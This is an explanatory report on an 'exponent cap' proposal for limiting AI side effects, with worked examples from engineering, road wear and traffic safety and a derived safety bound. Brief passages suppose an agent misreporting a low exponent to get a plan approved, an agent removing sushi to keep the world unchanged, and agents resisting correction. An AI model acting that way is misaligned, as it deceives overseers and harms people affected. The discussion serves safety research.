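# Using scaling exponents of action parameters to bound the side effects of AI actions

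## The proposal and the problem it addresses

An exponent cap is a proposed safety rule for AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to carry out a task. The rule would forbid actions whose unintended consequences grow too steeply as the agent increases a quantity such as a dose, a speed or a number of recipients. An action usually has several such quantities, and its unintended consequences grow at a different rate with each one. Adele Lopez suggested the rule in a few short paragraphs on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and called it a "half-baked idea for low-impact AI". Researchers who work on low-impact AI try to build agents that finish their task and otherwise leave the world much as it was.

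### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes and that is not part of its task. No malfunction is involved, because the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase.

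A penalty for breaking the vase would not deter the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to all the others, so it may cause a major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage on its task. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the current state of the environment may already reflect what people want. If so, a designer can get some protection by discouraging change in general, without knowing which changes would be bad.

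Some tasks require drastic changes, though. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but a robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, while the robot with the box can walk around the vase. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the cook however much its owner wanted the omelette. They therefore preferred a penalty, which a large enough reward for the task can outweigh.

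### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote the penalty in a form that covers most proposals in the field. In simplified notation:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent has acted, and b is the baseline, the course of events the designer compares it with, which is often what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The function d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ (zero or larger) sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation. Researchers call d, together with its baseline, an impact measure, a number for how much an agent changes the world, which they subtract from its reward to discourage side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein,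 2017) used an earlier notation, U = u − μR, where u is the task's utility, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight, called λ above.

To illustrate the effect of λ, suppose moving the box earns 10 points by the short route and 9 by the long one. Moving the box counts as a deviation of 1 from the baseline, and breaking the vase on the short route adds another 5. The short route then scores 10 − 6λ, the long route 9 − λ, and standing still 0. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.2 and never moves if λ is above 9. It does what its owner wanted only between those two values, which the designer isn't given in a real environment.

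*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes the same problem. If the penalty's weight is too large, the agent does nothing, and if it is too small, the agent may cause large unintended effects. According to the review, choosing the weight is an open problem even for a designer who already has the correct penalty function. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to avoid guessing the weight by replacing the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and derives guarantees on how often violations occur.

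The trade-off also appears in agents built on large language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), such agents could grant one another favors, some of which were traps that could harm a team not present to object. An explicit penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Part of the gain in safety therefore came from agents helping less.

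Choosing the baseline is also difficult. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, an agent that loses reward for any departure from it has a reason to stop other people from changing things too. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a toy sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once someone eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing as the baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

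Lindner and colleagues noted that inaction is a poor standard of safety for an agent driving a car on a highway, because doing nothing likely ends in a crash. They also described chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow into large ones. Almost any action there leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced, so the agent incurs a large penalty whatever it does. If the designer lowers λ so that the agent will act again, the penalty may no longer separate harmful side effects from ordinary changes in the environment.

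*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behavior. The baseline is easy to misread as a standard of good work, but the agent's performance is not graded against it.

The remaining term is d, the deviation itself. A poorly chosen d can fail to reflect the size of a side effect at all. Krakovna and colleagues showed that if d depends only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. Amodei and colleagues found a similar gap in a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit of influence under that measure, because the agent can only press it or not. Later measures do account for size. Lopez's suggestion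 concerns how that size changes when the agent does more of the same thing.

### From a board to a cap

An action parameter, x, is an adjustable quantity of an action, such as the speed at which the robot with the box crosses the room or the weight it carries. An effect variable, y, is a positive quantity that measures a side effect, such as the energy with which the robot would hit a vase. Doubling the total moving weight doubles that energy, while doubling the speed quadruples it, so an agent that is careless about speed gets into trouble sooner than one that is careless about weight.

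Lopez started from a piece of carpentry. Picture a board fixed directly to a wall at one end, with no other support. Make it twice as wide and it becomes twice as stiff. Make it twice as thick and it becomes eight times as stiff. Make it twice as long and it goes the other way, becoming eight times more compliant, which means that the same load bends it eight times as far. (The stiffness formula from engineering gives exactly these factors.)

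The scaling exponent, α, expresses each of these relationships as one number. It is the power to which the factor by which x changes must be raised to give the factor by which y changes. If doubling x multiplies y by eight, α is 3, because 2³ = 8.

| Dimension doubled | Stiffness becomes | Exponent for stiffness | Exponent for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2 times as large | 1 | −1 |
| Thickness | 8 times as large | 3 | −3 |
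| Length | one eighth as large | −3 | 3 |

Lopez then applied the observation to AI. The parameters of an agent's actions will also have scaling exponents, "or more generally, functions", since a real relationship may not follow a single power throughout. One way to lower the risk of high-impact actions would be to set a maximum scaling exponent that an agent's action is allowed to have, called the exponent cap. If the side effect were stiffness and the cap were 1, the agent could widen the board but could not change its thickness.

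The post does not explain why this should reduce risk, but one possible reason is that a high exponent magnifies errors. Making a board 10% too wide makes it 10% too stiff, but making it 10% too thick makes it 33% too stiff. The difference is much larger when an agent tries something on a small scale and then scales it up. A tenfold increase in x multiplies the effect by ten if the exponent is 1 and by a thousand if it is 3. A small trial is therefore a fair guide to the full-sized action when the exponent is low, but when the exponent is high, the trial can look harmless and the full-sized action can still be disastrous.

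A cap on α limits a rate of growth, while the deviation d in the penalty formula is an amount of change. An action with a small exponent can still do a great deal of damage if the damage was already large at the first trial or if the agent scales x up far enough, so a cap needs some further condition to limit harm.

### Lopez's reservations

Lopez attached three qualifications to the idea and judged that it was "probably not that useful". The first is that someone has to make sure the agent's model evaluates the exponent honestly. An agent usually predicts the consequences of its actions with its own model, and here the same model also produces the exponent that determines whether a plan may go ahead. If the agent gains from the plan, it also gains from a low estimate.

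Lopez also wrote that the idea would need a far more rigorous definition. One gap is the choice of the effect variable y. With the board's length as the action parameter, the exponent is −3 if y is stiffness, which is under any positive cap, but 3 if y is how far the board bends. A cap therefore protects people only if y measures the thing they want to keep small. The post also leaves open which parameters count, at what value of x to take the exponent when it varies, and where to set the cap.

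As a last qualification, Lopez thought the idea more useful for an AI that already has "high-level corrigible intent" and needs a general common sense about which experiments to try. In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that people can correct. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the property as preserving humans' ability to intervene even when that conflicts with the agent's current objectives. For example, a corrigible agent would let its operators switch it off halfway through a task, even though that leaves the task unfinished. An agent with corrigible intent aims to remain correctable, rather than just happening to have obeyed so far.

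Such an agent has no wish to slip a plan past its operators, so honesty is much less of a concern, but it may still not know what side effects its actions will have. For example, a well-meaning agent running field trials of a fertilizer might want a bigger result. If it treats more land, the runoff into a nearby stream might grow roughly in proportion to the area, but if it raises the concentration, the effect on the stream might grow much faster. An agent that keeps track of scaling exponents would have a reason to expand the area first and raise the concentration only in small steps, even if nobody had warned it about the stream.

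Used like this, the exponent works more as advice than as a restraint, and there is a little evidence that advice of this kind helps. Besides the penalty, *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested an automatic check that flagged downstream errors caused by agents' earlier edits. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favors but choose safer ways to do it. That experiment did not involve scaling exponents, and its feedback came after the damage, whereas a warning based on an exponent would have to come beforehand. Lopez's restriction also gives up most of the protection against an agent that does not want to be corrected, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

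The idea seems to have gone no further. Lopez's post is undated in its forum thread, and none of the comments there respond to it. Searches found no paper or experiment that implements a cap or penalty on scaling exponents, only general work on impact measures such as that of Armstrong and Levinstein. Any assessment therefore has to build on established results from other fields, above all engineering and statistics, where people routinely estimate exponents and rely on them. It also has to build on derivations made for this report, which nobody has tested on a working agent.

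## Scaling exponents and their use in engineering

Lopez's board follows the same power at every size. Most side effects are less regular, so a cap needs a definition of the exponent that works at one particular value of x:

α = d ln y / d ln x = (x / y) · (dy / dx)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and dy/dx is the ordinary slope of y against x. For a small change, α is the percentage change in y per one percent change in x. It has no units, so its value is the same in feet as in meters.

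On a log-log plot (a graph of ln y against ln x), α is the slope of the curve. If y = c·xᵃ, then ln y = ln c + a·ln x, which is a straight line with slope a. The constant c, which sets the size of the effect, only moves the line up or down. Where the curve bends upward, the exponent is rising.

Engineers often have only two measurements, so they use the slope of the straight line between the two points on a log-log plot, ln(y₁/y₀) / ln(x₁/x₀), as an average exponent. If an effect goes from 5 to 20 while x doubles, the average exponent is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, though the local exponent may be well below 2 at one end and well above it at the other.

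### The board's exponents

Engineers call a board fixed at one end a cantilever. Its stiffness k is the force at the free end that it takes to bend the board by one unit of distance:

k = E·w·t³ / (4L³)

Here w, t and L are the width, thickness and length, and E is the stiffness of the material. Taking logarithms gives ln k = ln E + ln w + 3 ln t − 3 ln L − ln 4, and the coefficients of ln w, ln t and ln L are 1, 3 and −3, the exponents that Lopez gave. Compliance is 1/k, and ln(1/k) = −ln k, so its exponents have the opposite signs. The formula holds for a board that is much longer than it is thick and bends only a little.

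The exponent for thickness is 3 because doubling the thickness doubles the amount of wood, the distance the outer layers have to stretch for a given bend, and the leverage with which they resist. Each of these factors has an exponent of 1, and the exponents add up to 3.

### Combining exponents

For any product y = u·v, the exponent of y is likewise the exponent of u plus the exponent of v. Suppose an agent emails an announcement to x people, and on average one in a hundred of them replies to everybody. Those x/100 replies each go to x people, so they put x²/100 messages into people's inboxes. The exponent of the number of messages is 1 + 1 = 2.

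Exponents multiply along a chain of causes. If the number of replies grows as the square of the number of recipients, and the time the mail server needs to clear the replies grows as the 1.5 power of the number of replies, then the clearing time has an exponent of 2 × 1.5 = 3 in the number of recipients.

For a sum, the exponent is an average of the parts' exponents, weighted by the size of each part. All the mail together comes to x + x²/100 messages, where the announcement has an exponent of 1 and the replies have an exponent of 2:

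| Recipients | Announcement messages | Reply messages (average) | Exponent of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.91 |

In a trial with ten recipients, the total would look almost proportional to x. As x grows, the part with the highest exponent comes to make up most of the total, however small it was at the start.

If an agent changes several parameters at once by the same percentage, their exponents add, so a board that is twice as wide, thick and long is only twice as stiff (1 + 3 − 3 = 1).

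### Exponential growth and thresholds

If y = exp(kx), where k is now a constant growth rate, then ln y = kx and the scaling exponent is kx, which rises in proportion to x without limit. With k = 0.1, the exponent is 1 at x = 10 and 10 at x = 100. Compound interest and an infection that spreads unchecked both grow this way, with time as x. Capping the exponent of such a process at c is equivalent to capping x at c/k.

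Scaling exponents are harder to use when a side effect begins only above a threshold. Suppose the soil beside a stream absorbs the first 9 kilograms of fertilizer and the rest runs off. For a dose of x kilograms above that threshold, the runoff is x − 9 kilograms and its exponent is x/(x − 9), which is 10 at 10 kilograms, 2 at 18 kilograms and 1.1 at 90 kilograms. The exponent is highest just above the threshold, where the runoff is smallest. Below 9 kilograms there is no runoff, and because zero has no logarithm there is no exponent, so an agent testing only these small doses would get no warning.

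The exponent stops being useful when the action works like a switch. Suppose a fuse blows at x = 10 and raises the damage from 1 to 100. The damage is flat on either side of 10, so the exponent there is zero. Measurements at 9 and 11 give an average exponent of 23, while measurements at 9.9 and 10.1 give 230, so the number mostly reflects the spacing of the measurements. The example from Amodei and colleagues of a button that cuts the power to a million houses has no x to vary.

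### What units can settle

Dimensional analysis can sometimes rule out many exponents before any experiment, because a physical relationship cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or meters. Its central result, the Buckingham Pi theorem, concerns dimensionless groups, which are products of powers of the inputs in which all the units cancel. If an output depends on m inputs, and those inputs involve k independent base units (such as the meter, the second and the kilogram), there are m − k independent groups. Any law for the output is then one product of powers of the inputs, which supplies the right units, multiplied by some function of the groups.

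When m equals k there are no groups, and the units fix every exponent. The radius of the fireball from a very large explosion depends, to a good approximation, on the energy released, the time since the explosion and the density of the air. Only one combination of these has the units of a length, so

radius = C · (energy · time² / density)^(1/5)

with exponents of 1/5, 2/5 and −1/5. The constant C has to come from elsewhere. The physicist G. I. Taylor famously used this reasoning to estimate the yield of a nuclear explosion from a photograph. Turned around, the formula makes the energy grow as the fifth power of the radius, so misreading the radius by 10% puts the energy off by about 60%.

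Units only partly determine the law for the board's stiffness. Stiffness depends on four inputs (E, w, t and L), whose units combine two base units, force and length. That leaves two dimensionless groups, w/L and t/L, so the law must have the form k = E·L·f(w/L, t/L). The exponent of E must therefore be 1, and the exponents of the three lengths must add up to 1, as 1, 3 and −3 do. But 2, 2 and −3 would also satisfy the units, and f need not be a product of powers at all, so finding the law requires a derivation from mechanics or experiments on boards.

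*Many physical laws are ridge functions* (Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino, 2016) analyzes fluid flowing in a pipe, where the units leave even more open. The velocity depends on five inputs: the fluid's density and viscosity, the pipe's diameter and roughness, and the drop in pressure per meter. These involve three base units, so the units don't determine how velocity depends on the two remaining dimensionless groups. In smooth (laminar) flow, the velocity is a pure product of powers, with exponents of 2 for diameter, 1 for pressure drop and −1 for viscosity in the textbook formula, but in turbulent flow the relationship is more complicated. Constantine and colleagues evaluated a computer model of each kind of flow at 161,051 combinations of input values and applied active subspaces, a technique for finding which combinations of the inputs matter. One combination was enough for laminar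 flow, but turbulent flow needed three. The inputs and their units are the same in both cases, so an engineer who knew only the units couldn't tell that the exponents change when the flow becomes turbulent.

In *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (2017), Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino listed other things the theorem leaves undetermined. Many sets of groups are equally valid, and the theorem does not determine which set to use or rank the groups by importance. Somebody also has to choose the input variables, which they described as challenging and time-consuming in practice. They contrasted physical systems with nonphysical ones, such as those social scientists study, where physical laws may not justify the method. The number of people who receive an email has no physical unit, so dimensional analysis would help an agent with a pipe or a board but not with the announcement email.

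### Enlarging a chemical reactor

Chemical engineers have to account for different scaling exponents when they move a reaction from a laboratory flask to a factory vessel. A reaction that gives off heat does so throughout the liquid, but a simple vessel loses that heat only through its wall. If engineers enlarge the vessel and keep its shape, the volume and the heat released grow as the cube of its length, while the wall's area grows only as the square. The heat that each square meter of wall has to carry therefore grows in proportion to the vessel's length, with an exponent of 3 − 2 = 1.

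For example, a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall as a one-liter flask holds a thousand liters. Its contents release a thousand times as much heat, but its wall has only a hundred times the area. If the liquid in the flask settled at 3°C above the coolant, the liquid in the large vessel would have to be about 30°C above it to lose heat fast enough.

The extra warmth also speeds up the reaction. The rate of many reactions roughly doubles for every 10°C increase, so 27°C more would multiply the heat release by about six, on top of the factor of a thousand. Heat loss rises only in proportion to the temperature difference. Past some size, there may be no temperature at which heat loss matches heat release, and the reaction runs away. The exponent of 3 is exact for volume, but it applies to heat release only while the temperature stays the same.

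Engineers can change the exponents by changing the design. If they add more tubes of the same size instead of building one larger vessel, heat and cooling surface both have an exponent of 1 in the number of tubes. They can also put cooling coils inside the vessel. Another common precaution is to feed in one ingredient slowly enough that the reaction never releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

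### Axle loads and road wear

The exponent for road wear comes from a very large experiment, not from geometry like the exponents for a reactor's volume and surface. The American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) sponsored the experiment, in which trucks drove over purpose-built roads near Ottawa, Illinois, from October 1958 to November 1960. Ten lanes carried different loads, from 2,000 pounds on a single axle to 48,000 pounds on a pair of axles. According to the Highway Research Board's *The AASHO Road Test* (1962), the surviving sections had taken 1,114,000 axle loads by the end. Many other sections had failed, which the engineers intended because they wanted to know how many passes a road could take.

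Addis and Whitmarsh (1981), in *Relative Damaging Power of Wheel Loads in Mixed Traffic*, described how engineers derived an exponent from this. A panel of road users scored ordinary roads from 0 to 5, and the engineers related these scores to measurements of roughness, ruts and cracks. They then used the same kinds of measurements to score the test sections, which started at about 4.2 and went out of service at about 1.5. A statistical fit gave the number of passes that would lower a section's score to 1.5. For single axles, that number was proportional to 1/(L + 1)^4.79, where L is now the axle load in thousands of pounds.

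Because of the "+ 1", this is not a pure power of the load. The local exponent is −4.79·L/(L + 1), which is −3.2 for an axle of 2,000 pounds and −4.5 for one of 18,000 pounds. The damage done by one pass is the inverse of the number of passes, so its exponent is positive. Engineers condensed such comparisons into the fourth-power rule, under which the damage per pass grows as the fourth power of the load. A 10-tonne axle then does 10,000 times the damage of a 1-tonne axle. In *Road User Charges Review* (2009), Newton and Ramdas calculated that a 10% increase in axle weight raises wear by 21% if the exponent is 2, by 46% if it is 4 and by 77% if it is 6.

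The Highway Research Board limited its findings to the harsh conditions at the test site. About 80% of the failures among the asphalt sections came in spring, after the frost had left the ground wet and weak. Each section had also carried wheels of only one weight, unlike any real road. Addis and Whitmarsh reran the AASHO equations with light and heavy wheels arriving in random order and found exponents from 2.4 to 6.6 instead of a single power, although they considered the lowest values an unrealistic product of the original equations. On a very strong road the exponent stayed between 3.0 and 4.1. On a weak road under heavy traffic it rose from 3.0 for a light wheel to 6.6 for the heaviest, so the rule underestimated the damage that the heaviest wheels did to weak, busy roads.

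The range is much wider across different kinds of damage. Newton and Ramdas reproduced a collection of the exponents in use around the world:

| Type of damage | Exponent for axle load |
|---|---|
| Steps forming at joints in concrete | 0.7 |
| Ruts in the asphalt surface only | 1.0–1.5 |
| Cracks in asphalt roads | 1.3–3.1 |
| Loss of serviceability in asphalt roads | 4.4 |
| Deformation of the ground underneath | 4.0–7.4 |
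| Cracks in concrete roads | 5.5–18 |

National design methods differ too. Belgium used an exponent of 4 for asphalt roads and 33 for semi-rigid ones, whereas Germany and the United Kingdom used one exponent for all road types. So the exponent of road wear, like the board's, depends heavily on the choice of effect variable.

New Zealand charges heavy vehicles according to the damage they do to roads, so it has long argued over the fourth-power rule. Tests on an indoor track there suggested exponents between 1.1 and 3.4, with higher values for weaker roads. The New Zealand Transport Agency (NZTA, 2017) reported that the exponent was higher for roads with a short life. NZTA's *Previous projects* describes the fourth power as conservative for state highways, but possibly too low for weak roads with little traffic. The consultants Sinclair Knight Merz defended the rule as a proven relationship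 for a wide range of road strengths, and pointed out that comparable countries still use it to design roads.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of the exponent. Newton and Ramdas noted that the choice of exponent has little effect on the cost of a new road, because designers build in margins anyway. The choice matters much more for charges, where one exponent has to cover every truck on every road. In 2008 the United Kingdom charged £1,850 a year for a five-axle truck of up to 40 tonnes and £1,200 for a six-axle truck of up to 44 tonnes. If the weight is spread evenly and the exponent is 4, the heavier truck does about 15% less damage, because each of its axles carries less.

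Governments also limit the load directly. When Addis and Whitmarsh wrote, the legal maximum per wheel was about 50 kilonewtons in the United Kingdom, and the highest limit in the European Economic Community was 65 kilonewtons. Under the fourth-power rule, a wheel at the higher limit does almost three times as much damage as a wheel at the UK limit.

### Traffic speed and road deaths

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed in 1982 that the number of crashes grows as a power of the average speed of traffic, with exponents of 2 for all injury crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes, and 4 for fatal crashes. He reasoned from kinetic energy, which grows as the square of speed. If the number of injury crashes and the share of them that are fatal each grow as the square of speed, then the number of fatal crashes grows as the fourth power, because exponents add when quantities are multiplied.

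Nilsson's later thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004), tested the model and found it valid for injury crashes, fatal crashes and the number of people injured, but not for the number of deaths, where it underestimated the effect of speed. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) still uses the fourth power, giving a 4% higher risk of a fatal crash for every 1% increase in average speed.

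Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, has re-estimated the exponents several times. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) drew on 526 estimates from 115 studies. For deaths, the best estimate was 4.6 on rural roads and freeways and 3.0 on urban and residential roads. The urban estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.5. The French road safety observatory ONISR (2019) lists the same urban figure. For crashes that only damaged property, the exponent across all roads was about 1.

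A constant exponent also implies that a cut from 20 to 15 km/h is as effective, in percentage terms, as a cut from 100 to 75 km/h, although hardly anyone dies in a crash at 20 km/h. Elvik wanted to remove this odd consequence. When Elvik grouped the estimates for injury crashes by initial speed, the average exponent was above 3 in every group from 80 km/h upward and mostly below 2 in the slower groups.

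Elvik therefore fitted an exponential curve, with a coefficient of 0.069 per km/h for fatal crashes. Its scaling exponent is 0.069 times the speed, or about 3.5 at 50 km/h and 6.9 at 100 km/h. The exponential and power curves each explained about 98% of the variation in the grouped data for fatal crashes, but at 115 km/h the exponential curve was nearly twice as steep. Formulas that fit past data about equally well can therefore give very different estimates of the effect of a small increase in speed.

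Newer data gave higher exponents. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only studies with data from after 2000 and estimated exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. It had far fewer estimates to work with than before, 18 for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. Some were extreme, with an average exponent for deaths of 16.4 at initial speeds between 110 and 120 km/h. These figures implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues found this implausible and put more trust in the results for 95 km/h and below.

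In one of the cases they used, Norway lowered the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on 393 kilometers of road. The average speed fell only from 85.1 to 82.2 km/h, while deaths fell by 22%. The exponent is therefore ln 0.78 / ln(82.2/85.1), or about 7. Because the speed changed so little, a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the exponent a lot.

Elvik and colleagues also suggested that better cars might be making the relationship steeper. A driver with stability control and emergency braking may be able to avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas the same driver in an older car would have crashed at both speeds. If that is right, the technology has both prevented crashes and raised the exponent. A strict cap on exponents would penalize the newer car for this improvement.

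Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries. *Review of Speed and road crashes relationship in low-and-middle-income countries* (Fondzenyuy, Shingo U. et al., 2025) found no conclusive evidence that either curve applies on the roads it reviewed, where cars often share the road with many other kinds of traffic. The direction of the effect is not in doubt there, but nobody has a reliable exponent for low- and middle-income countries, where 92% of road deaths happen, according to WHO.

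Research on these exponents supports the case for lower speed limits, and France and Sweden have reduced the limit on rural two-lane roads from 90 to 80 km/h. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* reviewed eleven cases of changed limits or automatic speed control and recommended basing limits on the Safe System approach, which accepts that people make mistakes and starts from what the human body can survive. WHO estimates that a pedestrian hit by the front of a car is 4.5 times as likely to die at 65 km/h as at 50 km/h, which gives an average exponent of 5.7. Speed limits address this steep rise in risk by capping x, as axle limits and feed rates do, without changing the exponent.

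## When a cap on exponents limits the side effect

A cap on the exponent does not restrict the action parameter x, so it can limit a side effect only if someone has also measured the size of that side effect at some starting value of x.

### The bound

Since the exponent is the slope of ln y against ln x, the total rise in ln y from a starting value x₀ to a larger value x is the integral of the exponent over that stretch:

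ln y(x) − ln y(x₀) = ∫ α d(ln x), taken from x₀ to x

If α never goes above some number a along the way, the integral is at most a·ln(x/x₀). Undoing the logarithms gives

y(x) ≤ y(x₀) · (x/x₀)^a

If a curve on a log-log plot starts at a known point and its slope never exceeds *a*, it cannot rise above the straight line of slope *a* through that point.

For example, suppose an agent treats a pond with x kilograms of a chemical that kills algae, and the harm to the rest of the pond is y = x + 0.01x³ in some suitable unit. The first term dominates at small doses and the second at large ones. The exponent is (1 + 0.03x²) / (1 + 0.01x²):

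| Dose (kg) | Harm | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 100 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2.98 |

The exponent approaches 3 but never reaches it, so 3 is a valid cap at every dose. A reference action is one the agent has already tried, with a side effect that its operators measured and found acceptable. Suppose the reference action is a 10-kilogram dose, which caused a harm of 20. With a cap of 3, the harm from 20 kilograms is at most 20 × 2³ = 160, compared with an actual harm of 100.

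The cap has to hold over the whole range from x₀ to x, including doses that nobody has tried. Here the exponent is 2 at the reference dose of 10 kilograms, but it rises above 2 at larger doses and reaches 2.6 at 20 kilograms. An agent that looked only at the exponent of its reference action might assume a cap of 2 and expect a harm of at most 20 × 2² = 80, which is too low.

A valid cap can still give a useless bound if the reference action is too small. With 1 kilogram as the reference, the same cap of 3 guarantees only that the harm from 20 kilograms is below 1.01 × 20³ = 8,080, about 80 times the true figure.

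### Conditions that are easy to miss

The side effect at the reference action must be positive. A fertilizer trial below the 9-kilogram threshold produces no runoff, and putting y(x₀) = 0 into the formula would give a bound of zero at every dose, which is false above the threshold.

The side effect also must not jump, because the integral would leave out a jump like the one from the blown fuse. A stricter version of the cap rules out upward jumps by requiring the average exponent between any two values of x to be at most a. An upward jump breaks this cap when the two values are on either side of the jump and close enough together.

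A percentage error in the measured harm of the reference action causes the same percentage error in the bound. If the true harm from 10 kilograms could be 20% higher than the operators measured, the bound for 20 kilograms rises by 20%, from 160 to 192.

The cap also doesn't bound the side effect when x decreases. A board's compliance has an exponent of −3 in its thickness, which is below any positive cap, but halving the thickness makes the board eight times as compliant. If an agent may reduce x as well as increase it, the exponent needs a floor too, most simply set by capping the exponent's absolute value.

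### Several parameters at once

When an action has several parameters, each exponent describes what happens when the agent changes one of them and holds the others fixed. Suppose the agent multiplies the parameters by factors r₁, r₂ and so on, none of them below 1, and the exponents stay at or below a₁, a₂ and so on throughout. Then

new side effect ≤ old side effect × r₁^a₁ × r₂^a₂ × … × rₙ^aₙ

If the exponents are capped at 1 for the area of land an agent fertilizes and at 2 for the fertilizer concentration, doubling both the area and the concentration multiplies the runoff by at most 2 × 4 = 8.

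Capping each parameter's exponent separately can still allow a large increase in the side effect. If an action has ten parameters, each with an exponent of 1, doubling all ten multiplies the side effect by 1,024. To prevent this, a designer would have to cap the sum of the exponents.

The caps must also hold for combinations of values. Suppose an agent adds amounts u and v of two chemicals that react with each other, and the harm is 1 + uv. Starting from 0.1 of each, it raises u to 1 and finds an exponent of at most 0.09. Raising v instead gives the same result. If the agent used 0.09 as the cap for both exponents, it would expect a harm of at most about 1.5 from raising both amounts to 1. The actual harm is 2, because each exponent grows with the amount of the other chemical and reaches 0.5 when both amounts are 1.

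### What an exponent leaves out

Multiplying a side effect by a constant leaves its exponent unchanged. Suppose a second pond chemical causes a harm of 1,000,000x. Its exponent is 1 at every dose, so a cap of 1.5 would allow any amount of it. The same cap would forbid more than 5.8 kilograms of the first chemical, though at that dose the first chemical's harm is only 7.7 and the second's is 5.8 million.

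A catastrophe can have an exponent near zero. Suppose 100 kilograms of a poison kills 998 of the 1,000 fish in a pond. Doubling the dose can kill at most two more, so the average exponent between 100 and 200 kilograms is below 0.003. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records does no more damage by running the command ten times than by running it once. If a designer checks the exponent only at the planned value of x, the worst actions may pass most easily, because they have already done almost all the damage they can.

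The most serious objection to using exponents alone is that they leave out the constant. The bound takes the constant from a measurement, y(x₀), so it works only for more of an action that somebody has already tried. A new kind of action has no such measurement, and a small first trial doesn't solve the problem, because the bound doesn't limit the harm from that trial. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with agents that learn by trying actions, makes the more general point that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how an unknown environment behaves.

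Ignoring the constant has one advantage. If the fish in another pond are twice as sensitive at every dose, the slope of the harm curve doubles but the exponent stays the same. The operators could then keep their cap and need only a new reference measurement.

### Expanding from a safe starting point

Rearranging the bound gives the largest x that is certain to keep the side effect below a limit H:

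x = x₀ · (H / y(x₀))^(1/a)

With a harm limit of 200 and an exponent cap of 3, an agent that measures a harm of 20 at 10 kilograms can safely increase the dose to 21.5 kilograms. There it measures a harm of about 122, so it can go to 25.4 kilograms. After measuring again, it can go to 25.9 kilograms, almost exactly the dose at which the harm reaches 200. This assumes the pond recovers between trials, since repeated small doses can otherwise add up to a large one.

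Machine learning researchers have studied almost the same procedure for more than a decade under the name safe Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization is a way to find good settings for something that is expensive to test, such as a robot's controller. After each test, the algorithm updates a statistical model and uses it to choose the next setting to test. The model, usually a Gaussian process, gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting. In the safe version, every test must be acceptable, as well as the final result.

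Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the highest value of an unknown function f, such as a patient's response to a treatment, while keeping f at or above a safety threshold h. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast f can change per unit of distance between settings. If measurements were exact, SafeOpt could declare a new setting x safe whenever some setting x′ already known to be safe satisfies

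f(x′) − L · distance(x′, x) ≥ h

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lower end of the model's confidence interval in place of f(x′). From the settings it has classified as safe, it selects those that might be the best or might help it classify more settings as safe, then tests the one whose value is most uncertain. It may never find the best setting overall, because an unsafe region can separate that setting from the starting point.

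An exponent cap is the same rule in logarithmic coordinates. Let f be −ln y, so that a high f means little harm, and let the threshold be −ln H. Measure distance as the difference in ln x, which SafeOpt's definition permits because it accepts any proper measure of distance. With L = a, the condition for increasing x becomes

−ln y(x₀) − a · ln(x/x₀) ≥ −ln H

which rearranges to y(x₀)·(x/x₀)^a ≤ H, the bound above. A Lipschitz constant also limits changes in both directions, so it corresponds to a cap on the exponent's absolute value.

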